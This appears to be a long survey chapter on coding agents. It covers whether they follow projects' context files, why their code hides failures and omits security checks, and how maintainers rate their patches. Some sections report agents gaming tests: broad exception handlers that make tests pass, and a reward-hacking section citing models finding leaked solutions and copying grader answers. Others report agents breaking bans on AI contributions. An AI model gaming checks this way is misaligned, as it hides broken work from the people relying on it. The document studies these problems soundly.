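Many projects now write their conventions down specifically for agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories. Nearly all of these files contain rules, most often about code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. Agents normally load the file automatically, so the model has the rules in its context from the start.

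Context files help with some goals more than others. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written such files. With the developers' files, the agents solved 2.4% more tasks on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With model-generated files, they solved slightly fewer on average. Both kinds of file led agents to explore and test more, and the model-generated ones raised costs by 20% to 23%.

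These results are weak evidence about unstated requirements, however. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so the researchers had a model rewrite all of them as detailed specifications. A context file could then add little about what the code should do. Gloaguen and colleagues also report that the agents followed the files' instructions well, and recommend context files for unusual conventions.

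A study of everyday work found much lower compliance. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex from 268 repositories. A language model extracted instructions whose effects should be visible in the changed files, and another wrote a small script to check each one. The team could test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to.

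Few individual instructions had a rate near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, never followed 37.3%, and followed only 8.3% some of the time. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, which makes all-or-nothing results more likely. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were followed either every time or never.

Faulty scripts may account for part of the split. One of the researchers inspected 94 scripts and found that only 71.3% checked what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example in the context file, such as a particular filename, as the rule. Such a script would report a violation in nearly every commit, making it look as if agents never followed the instruction. Other scripts were too lenient, so the true compliance rate could be higher or lower than 59.8%.

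The two studies also measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues tracked what agents did during controlled tasks, including which tools they used, while Voria and colleagues looked at the finished files. An agent that reads "run the tests with this command" needs the command straight away, but it can finish the task without returning to a rule about naming files.

An experiment that shows the agent a single rule avoids some of these problems. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, used 106 issues from 49 repositories with rules about contributions made with AI. Some of these projects require contributors to disclose AI use, some require certain checks before submission, and some ban such contributions. The researchers first ran four agents in the unchanged repositories, then repeated the tasks with the exact wording of the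 rule in the context file. Separately, they gave agents that had broken a rule one message that named the rule and asked for a correction.

| Rule | Compliance in the unchanged repository | Compliance with the rule in the context file | Compliance after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 20% to 77% | 55% to 97% |
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 8% to 92% | 90% to 100% |
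| Do not contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 23% |

The ranges cover the four agents, and most of the figures come from roughly 20 to 30 runs. The last column also counts the runs that had complied without a message. For disclosure, three of the four agents improved greatly once they had the rule, so missing knowledge was a large part of the problem. Having the rule about checks made almost no difference. Nearly all of the agents ran the checks after the message, so they were able to, but they did not do it unprompted even when they had the rule.

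A ban is different because it conflicts with the user's request for a patch. If an agent writes the patch anyway, that is better evidence of which instruction it prioritizes than of what it knows about the project.

### Not looking and not complying

In the unchanged repositories, Yang and colleagues found that agents opened the file with the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting cases where the agent loaded the rule automatically. Of the 248 violations, 242 (97.6%) happened without the agent having opened that file. Some of those agents might have broken the rule even if they had read it, as the results for the required checks show, so failure to look may not have caused all of these violations. Separating failure to look from failure to comply requires comparing the same tasks with and without the rule.

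In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a much larger scale. They extracted 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and wrote a program to check each one. Django, for example, requires contributors to test for true or false values with `assertIs`. An agent's patch used `assertTrue` instead and still passed the whole test suite.

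The rules differ so much that a model can't rely on what it has learned from other projects. Only 12 of the 823 rules resemble one in another project, and some conflict. For example, Django's rules call for an issue number in the commit message, while those of Flask, another web framework, forbid it.

Four models, each in two scaffolds, attempted all 500 tasks in two settings. In one, the prompt gave the agents the web addresses of the rules and told them to read the rules before starting. In the other, the prompt told them to read the rules in a local file. Agents tried to fetch the online rules in only 28.9% of runs and succeeded in 12.6%. They opened the local file in 91.6% of runs.

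On average, agents followed about 57% of the applicable rules when they had to look them up and about 66% when the rules were in the local file. Having the rules in the local file therefore cut violations by only about a fifth, from about 43 to 34 per 100 applicable rules.

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of rule. These are the compliance rates, in percent, for agents using the OpenHands scaffold.

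| Kind of rule | Rules online | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages and other version-control conventions | 63.4 | 90.1 |
| Pull-request and release details | 39.6 | 58.9 |
| Code quality | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Disclosure and other rules on AI use | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| Tests | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Language and framework style | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Documentation | 62.2 | 62.6 |

Commit messages best support the explanation that agents break conventions because they don't know them. The format is arbitrary but easy to follow once known, and the local file prevented nearly three quarters of the violations. The file could add little for language style, because agents already followed most of those rules without it. They had probably learned the usual style from public code. For documentation, agents broke more than a third of the rules with or without the file.

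Failure to comply does not explain all of the remaining four fifths. Agents skipped the local file in 8.4% of runs. Two engineers reviewed 150 of the checking programs and rejected about one in eight, so some apparent violations are not real. The rules also come from the projects' latest documentation, while the tasks use older code, so an agent that imitated the surrounding code may have followed a convention that has since changed. Some projects have more than a hundred rules, and following all of them while fixing a bug may be harder than following one. Even with generous allowances for these factors, failure to comply is probably the largest cause of violations of written rules in this experiment.

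The PRAXIS results suggest that missing knowledge matters more for conventions that are unstated but visible in the code, since short notes raised the share of solved tasks by 13 percentage points. This knowledge can also be in a file the agent has to edit, as with the Tiktoken patch. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and stronger models may follow written rules more reliably.

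### What only people know

These figures all leave out knowledge that was never recorded. Researchers can test whether a model follows a convention only if a document or some code shows what the convention is, so a benchmark built from repositories can't include an agreement made over lunch or a requirement known only to a client. The share of everyday mistakes caused by missing such knowledge is therefore unknown. It could be large in a company where staff settle most things in conversation.

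A lot of this knowledge is about how new code should fit with existing code, and people write it down once they notice that an agent lacks it. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, examined 91 sets of rules that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. One rule was "Before implementing common tasks, check for existing utilities", which an experienced colleague would do without being told. Another was to follow the style of the surrounding code even where it differs from the general style guide. Zarzycki found that developers had edited 81.8% of context files after creating them.

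Developers seldom write down why a rule exists. According to Zarzycki, 74.0% of the instructions in context files have no stated reason, and developers cite an incident or other evidence for any rule in only 10.8% of the repositories with such files. Naur thought that knowing the reasons was part of what separated a compiler's authors from people who had only its documentation. Suppose the company's context file contains the rule "Leave telephone numbers out of exports." An agent that follows this rule would still include a new column of customers' home addresses. If the file also recorded that an earlier export had sent personal details to an outside firm, the agent would have grounds to leave out the addresses too, or at least to ask.

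## Why does generated code hide failures and omit security checks?

An agent can't take the agreement on telephone numbers into account unless someone writes it down. Other requirements are so widely shared that hardly anyone thinks to write them down. For example, a shop must not treat a failed payment as completed, and a visitor to its website must not be able to read the files on its server. Models are trained on a great deal of text about both subjects, yet their code often breaks such requirements while appearing to work.

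### A payment that fails

When a step in a program goes wrong, the program usually raises an exception, which interrupts the normal sequence and passes control back through the calling functions until one of them handles the problem. If none does, the program stops with an error message. In Python, `try` marks steps that may fail, and `except` marks what to do if they do. The following function charges a customer's card in a way that programmers often complain about in model-written code.

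```python
def charge(order):
    try:
        receipt = bank.charge(order.card, order.total)
        return {"status": "ok", "receipt": receipt.number}
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Could not charge card")
        return {"status": "ok", "receipt": None}
```

An experienced programmer might write this instead.

```python
def charge(order):
    try:
        receipt = bank.charge(order.card, order.total, key=order.id)
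    except ConnectionError as error:
        raise PaymentUnconfirmed(order.id) from error
    return {"status": "ok", "receipt": receipt.number}
```

Suppose the network fails while the shop waits for the bank's answer, so that `bank.charge` raises a `ConnectionError`. The first function writes to a log file and returns "ok". The rest of the shop's software then marks the order as paid and sends the goods. If the request never reached the bank, the shop has given the goods away, and its staff will find out only when they read the log or compare the orders with the bank statement.

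The second function raises a new exception that contains the order number. The sale stops there, and the shop can tell the customer that the payment is unconfirmed. The bank may have taken the money before the connection dropped, so the programmer also passes the order number as a key. If the shop tries again, a bank that supports such keys recognises the repeated request and doesn't charge the customer twice.

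The first version can also hide mistakes in the program itself. `except Exception` catches almost every kind of error, including the one Python raises when a function does not exist. If a model had invented the name `bank.charge`, the first version would return "ok" for every order without charging anyone. The second version would stop at the first order with an error message containing the wrong name.

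Code should sometimes continue after an error. An online shop can leave out its "customers also bought" panel when the service behind it is down, because the rest of the page doesn't need it. *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a function that returns 0 if it can't read a number from a database. The code that calls the function can't distinguish a stored 0 from a lost connection, and the number might be an item's price.

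### Do models hide failures more often than people?

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checkers on code before and after 302,579 commits by five AI coding tools. About 9% of the commits introduced a detectable problem. The most common was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all the problems in Python code. In one commit to ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a passage that tries to load a data file but ignores any error and continues. Somebody fixed it within hours. The study didn't compare the tools with people, so it doesn't show whether the tools write more broad handlers than programmers do.

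In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) attempted that comparison. AIRA is a framework of 15 checks for what Parris calls failure truthfulness, meaning that a program's outputs accurately reflect whether it has succeeded. For example, the checks look for code that returns a success message after an important step has failed, or that carries on as if ready after part of its start-up has gone wrong. Software performs 13 of the checks, and the other two need a human reviewer. The list is useful for reviewing any code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

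Parris ran the automatic checks on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. The table shows the number of failures for some of the checks.

| Check | Files attributed to agents | Files by people |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions caught and suppressed | 263 | 185 |
| Safeguards relaxed in some environments | 23 | 13 |
| Scattered fallback values | 33 | 35 |
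| Return values that confuse "absent" with "failed" | 30 | 32 |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |

The agents' files had about 40% more failures in exception handling than the human files, but no more fallback values. The first result needs caution because Parris designed the checks to find the faults that the hypothesis behind AIRA predicts, and acknowledges that some flagged passages are harmless in context. The matching also did not account for the software's purpose, although a program that depends on many outside services needs more exception handling than a collection of mathematical formulas. A single file can also greatly affect the totals. In an earlier comparison with 300 files on each side, one human file accounted for 22 of the 32 serious findings in the human TypeScript code.

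That earlier comparison also found more suppressed exceptions in the agents' files, 61 against 43. So models may well write more broad handlers than people, but both results come from Parris's own checks, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

Some older models had almost the opposite fault and usually left out error handling. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) tested models on scripts for construction-site safety and found error handling in only 3.3% of GPT-4o-Mini's scripts and 23.3% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. A program without error handling may crash, but the crash at least shows that something is wrong. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written code was less robust than the human reference code in 43.1% of cases. The gap was larger in the conditions that guard against unusual situations than in exception handling.

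Models seem to miss exceptions mainly because they don't consider them unless prompted, rather than because they know too little about them. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the result of running short programs. When the correct answer was an exception, GPT-5.2 got it right about 15% of the time. That rose to about 81% when the researchers added an instruction and an example about exceptions to the prompt.

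### Tests that follow the normal path

Both versions of the payment function would pass a typical test, which replaces the bank with a stand-in that always accepts the card. Only a test whose stand-in drops the connection would reveal the difference, and agents' pull requests often lack such tests.

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents. Half of the pull requests that changed program code changed no tests. For projects whose tests they could run, the researchers recorded which new lines the tests executed. In Python, the tests missed 81.0% of the lines in exception-handling blocks and 82.3% of the lines that raise exceptions, compared with 63.1% of ordinary assignments. In Java, they missed 67.5% of the lines that raise exceptions and only 16.1% of assignments. These figures include the projects'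 existing tests as well as the agents' own. The study did not compare the agents with human programmers, many of whom also neglect to test how code handles failures.

A log may be the only trace of a failure that no test covers. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) found that agents changed logging less often than people in 58.4% of 81 repositories. When explicitly asked for logging, the agents failed to comply 67% of the time. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the logs, usually without first raising the problem in a review.

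### Code that works but is not secure

People who ask for a feature usually describe what it should do for honest users and seldom list what it must refuse to do for an attacker. Trying the feature out won't reveal the missing security checks. For example, a page that imports files will work with ordinary files even if a specially prepared one could let an attacker take over the server.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can exploit) in projects written in seven programming languages. For each one, they removed the vulnerable code and gave an agent three separate tasks: rewriting the missing functions, the missing files, and a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a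 known attack succeeded against it.

The code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, depending on the model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks, and the other five did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. The researchers repeated the test with four of the models after adding a one-sentence reminder to write secure code. The table shows percentages of tasks, first without the reminder and then with it.

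| Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 |

For three of the models, then, a large part of the problem was that the prompt lacked a security reminder. They could write many of the defences but did not do so unasked. Even with the reminder, more than half of the tasks still ended without code that both worked and was secure.

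Even a careful agent can miss a defence. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a component that imports settings from an archive of YAML files, a text format for structured data. Some YAML parsers (programs that read the format) will also create any program objects a file names, which is dangerous when the file comes from a stranger. Kimi-K3 read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines of code, tested them with its own 33 checks and fixed a fault with damaged archives. The result passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the parser's default mode. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe mode and passed all the tests.

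The success rate depended strongly on the kind of defence needed. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts were working and secure when the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a reserved area. Good code normally prevents such errors with a check right where they could occur. The rate was only 0.7% when the danger was revealing information to the wrong people, and the reminder hardly helped. To avoid wrongly including customers' telephone numbers in an export, for example, the programmer has to know who will see it and what they are allowed to see.

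Wu and colleagues chose places where a vulnerability was known to be possible, and for the public projects they favoured larger repositories and more extensive repairs, so the low scores don't mean that three quarters of all model-written code is insecure. Human programmers had left a vulnerability in every one of these places, so the scores also don't show that models do worse than people. In ordinary repositories, Mao and colleagues found that security differences between model-written and human code depended on the programming language. The benchmark does show that when code works, that is poor evidence that it is secure, at least for models up to Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.2.

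Agents can leave out a defence even when security is the whole task. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent frameworks with an old model, GPT-4o-mini, on code that needed a security repair or a secure rewrite. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the result passed the functional checks but was insecure, and in nearly half of these a necessary protection was missing. One program passed text from outside straight to the operating system as a command. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place.

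### Copying flaws from nearby code

Agents also imitate the existing code in a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred. The researchers removed the code at each place and prepared two versions of the project, one in which similar code elsewhere was secure and one in which it was not. They then asked agents to fill in the missing code in both versions.

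The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that compiled and withstood the known attack fell from 91.0% with secure code nearby to 42.0% with insecure code nearby. In one task, the model read a similar function in a neighbouring file. It included a check on the size of the data when that function had one, and left the check out when the researchers had removed it from that function. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points and the smallest was 25.

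The effect was smaller in a second experiment, where the agents built complete web services alongside unrelated ones and did not need the existing code. Compared with having no existing services, insecure ones lowered the share of new services that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The researchers also asked the agents to explain their choices, and in 76.5% of cases the explanation was that they had followed other code in the project. Such explanations may be unreliable, but the experiment supports this one because only the nearby code had changed.

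This complicates the advice to follow a project's conventions. Telling the agents to match the existing structure and style made them copy more of both the flaws and the protections. For the model GLM 5.3, it raised the loss caused by insecure code nearby from 4.5 to 9.0 points. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the copying in the C and C++ projects, but every agent still did worse with insecure code nearby.

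### Does training reward code that hides failures?

Many programmers blame reinforcement learning for the broad exception handlers. Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, joked that training had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions" and called for better rewards. The LessWrong post makes the same argument, and a small calculation shows how training could have this effect.

If training gives the model a reward of 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and no test makes the network fail, both versions of the payment function receive a reward of 1. Mishandling an untested failure doesn't lower the reward, so training favors neither version. This alone would leave how the model already writes code unchanged, and would not make broad handlers more common.

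Now suppose the function also sends a confirmation email. The tests run this step but don't check whether the email arrives. In one attempt out of ten, the model makes a mistake in the email code that raises an exception. Without a handler, the exception stops the function and the tests fail, so the average reward is 0.9. With a handler that catches every exception, the tests pass every time and the average is 1. The model would therefore learn to add such handlers, even though they only hide the broken email code. A test that checked whether the email arrived would remove this advantage.

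Parris proposes a similar mechanism for training on human ratings. People who try a program notice a crash at once, but may give a good rating to a program that returns a plausible wrong answer. The two mechanisms could operate together, since developers use both kinds of training.

There is good evidence that models trained on tests sometimes try to pass the tests without doing the task properly. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, cites a 2025 METR report of models that found leaked solutions or copied the grader's answers. In an experiment with 20 tasks from large open-source projects, Gui found that every model except Claude Opus 4.8 tried at least once to find an existing solution instead of working one out, mostly on the harder tasks. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes the same problem during training, where some kinds of shortcut reached rates of about 20% before its developers added defences.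 *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that passing the tests doesn't show that the agent produced a patch legitimately.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents a specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The researchers call this gap reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Some of the gap may be ordinary error, however, because features that work separately can fail together even when the code wasn't written just to pass the tests.

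These studies make the reward explanation plausible by showing that agents can come to pursue a passing result at the expense of the task. But none of them measured broad exception handlers, and searching for a leaked answer is quite different from habitually writing `except Exception`.

### Or do the flaws come from the training data?

Models first learned mostly from code written by people, which contains the same faults. Parris found 185 failures in exception handling in the human-written files he scanned. A model that predicts likely code will reproduce such faults even if training never rewards it for hiding errors.

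*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on how flaws in training data relate to flaws in generated code. It identifies 12 recurring links between the two, but treats the data as one contributor alongside the model's design, its later training, the prompt and the way the software selects tokens.

The most direct sign that models inherit flaws from their training data comes from Wu and colleagues, whose security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol also occasionally replaced a strict check with a more lenient one. The agents had no network access and the researchers had removed the original code, so the models must have learned these versions in training.

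Inherited flaws and tests that ignore security seem enough to explain missing security checks. Models learn to write insecure code in pretraining, and nothing in the later training makes them less likely to write it. Broad exception handlers are harder to explain by inheritance alone if models write more of them than people do. But models could have learned the habit from the many tutorials and short examples in public code, which may handle errors more carelessly than the established projects in Parris's comparison.

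Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. A model fresh from pretraining doesn't reliably follow requests, so they could give both versions the openings of the same functions to complete. If broad handlers appeared in 10% of the completions before and 25% after, the later training would have added most of them. If the rate was 25% both times, the model must already have learned them from the data. Parris proposes a similar comparison for training on human ratings.

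A more expensive experiment would pretrain two models, one on ordinary code and one on code without broad handlers, and then give both the same reinforcement learning on tests. If the second model still wrote broad handlers, they would have to come from the rewards. Adding tests for network failures and attacks would not show where a bad habit came from, because better rewards could remove it whatever its origin. Removing the habit would still help a developer who wants the payment function to report its failures.

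## How does model-written code fare when maintainers and employers judge it?

The payment function that returns "ok" after a lost connection would pass a typical test, but a maintainer who read it would probably send it back. A model's score on a test-based benchmark can therefore overstate how useful its code would be to a project. Maintainers judge code when they decide whether to merge it, and employers judge it by the results of using it.

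### Would maintainers merge the patches?

In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and colleagues at METR published a study of patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts an issue as solved if the project's tests pass. They recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning package), one from Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three older versions of Claude had written for 95 issues.

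The maintainers saw each patch as a pull request in a private copy of the project, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. The projects' automatic checks could not run there, so the researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed the tests. The researchers also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason.

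Maintainers can also reject good patches, because some of their decisions are matters of taste. To measure this, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although they rated about 85% as at least four fifths of the way to a patch they would merge. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%.

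On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score, or 24.2 points below with the adjustment. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment. METR concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

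The researchers also expressed the difference as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take on an issue that the model has an even chance of solving. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests, but about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both are rough estimates because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

Maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests mainly because the patches did not properly fix the reported problem, broke other code, or had quality problems, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its patch passed without properly solving the issue. On many issues where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches failed only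 on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. That difference fell to 4.1 points a year when the researchers counted only models that were the best available at their release, and in scikit-learn the gap narrowed.

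METR does not claim that the models had reached a basic limit. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human patches in the study had already been reviewed and revised. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

### Stricter standards for newer models

No one appears to have repeated this study with the strongest models of 2026. The closest substitute is Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode, which scores patches against maintainers' own criteria. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), developers from 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. They marked some requirements as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and other patches are scored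 on the remaining requirements. One check runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there can't detect the problem the patch is supposed to solve.

In one task, the agent had to write a `LOG_WARNING` function and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. The output is the same either way. But if a programmer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The requirement to use the function for the whole message was a blocker, so this working patch would score zero. A low FrontierCode score therefore doesn't mean most of the code fails to run.

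In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition made the requirements stricter and put more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a related part of the program that the request did not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%. Grok 4.7 fell further, from 47.6% to 28.6%.

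These requirements may be stricter than the projects' own reviews. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the patch that the project merged, partly because checks found faults in the merged patches. There is also no independent measurement, since the scores in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* come from Cognition.

The developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) ran a narrower test of whether models use the framework's own functions or write replacements. Claude Fable 5.1 recalled the right function without a hint in 26 of 63 runs (41%) and wrote its own replacement in eight. Claude Opus 5 recalled the right function in 20 runs and wrote a replacement in 14. A replacement may pass the checks, but it duplicates code the framework already provides.

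### Faults that maintainers miss

Maintainers can also accept code that doesn't achieve its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that agents wrote to speed up slow programs. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. Only one in nine of the agents' fixes included a test of speed, so maintainers often had little besides the description and the code to judge them by.

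A similar pattern appears in refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged 73.5% of agents' refactoring pull requests. Many of the merged ones introduced new warnings from the checking tool Pylint, although they often removed old ones too.

A merge shows that a maintainer found a patch acceptable. It is good evidence that the code is readable and fits the project, since a maintainer can judge both by reading it, but weaker evidence about speed or rare failures, which usually take measurement to find.

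### Tests that reject good code

Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do, because some tests reject correct code. OpenAI examined this fault in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. A filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

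Overly strict tests require details that the task doesn't mention. Suppose the programmer who first built the export button put the export code in a function named `orders_to_file` and wrote a test that calls it by that name. An agent that names its function `export_orders` will fail the test even if the button works. The test was fine for its original purpose, which was to check one particular solution.

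Underspecified or misleading descriptions also lower scores unfairly. Tests that cover too little raise them unfairly, because an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named inadequate test coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, the model with that score must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the sound ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and memorized solutions could explain others.

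Two checks of SWE-bench Verified suggest very different rates of wrongly rejected code, but neither figure applies to the whole benchmark. METR's maintainers checked a small set of patches that had failed the benchmark and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues. The patches came from only three projects and were not a random sample. OpenAI's earlier audit found flaws in more than half of the tasks it re-examined, but those were tasks that its model did not reliably solve, where faulty tests are more likely.

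### What evidence from everyday work can show

Employers need to know more than whether a single patch is acceptable. METR (2026) compares benchmarks, trials, usage data and surveys as ways of measuring what AI can do, and finds that each misses different things. The table makes the same kind of comparison for code quality and adds maintainers' reviews and incident reports.

| Evidence | What it can show about code quality | Main weakness |
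|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with tests | Whether the code does what the tests check | Tests can be too strict or too weak, and they ignore design |
| Maintainer review | Whether the people responsible would accept the code | Reviewers disagree and miss faults that need measurement |
| Randomised trial | How long it takes to get code to an acceptable standard | Trials are small, and newer tools appear before the results |
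| Incident report | How a particular failure happened | It doesn't show how many other changes went well |
| Usage figures | How much model-written code people keep | They don't count later repairs |
| Survey | What developers and managers have noticed | People misjudge their own gains and losses |

Studies that follow code after a merge could fill some of these gaps, but *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that their results depend heavily on how researchers define and count a change.

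### Trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

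The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected them to take 24% less time, and afterwards still believed they had taken 20% less.

The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards, and the developers knew the code well. An experienced person has the greatest advantage over a model under these conditions. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other settings or later models. Since the projects rarely merge code with obvious mistakes, the trial mainly measures how long developers take to reach a high standard, and provides little evidence about how many faults remain.

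A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported the results in February. Negative figures mean tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning participants | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new participants | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

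Both later intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish a speedup. It also probably underestimates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

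METR now thinks AI probably made developers faster by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. Some participants said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, differed depending on whether they had used AI. The trial did not adjust for this, so some of the times it compares are for work of unequal quality.

### What developers and managers report

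Developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect, so survey answers should be treated with caution. When METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had changed the value of their work, the median answers to its three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. The median reported increase in speed was to 3 times as fast. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR's researchers could inspect public work by two of them and were confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

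Companies that sell testing and debugging tools also publish surveys, and they benefit if customers worry about faulty code. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering managers at large firms by Undo, a debugging company. In the survey, 81% said their organisations had had an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The managers said engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% said they released software no faster than before.

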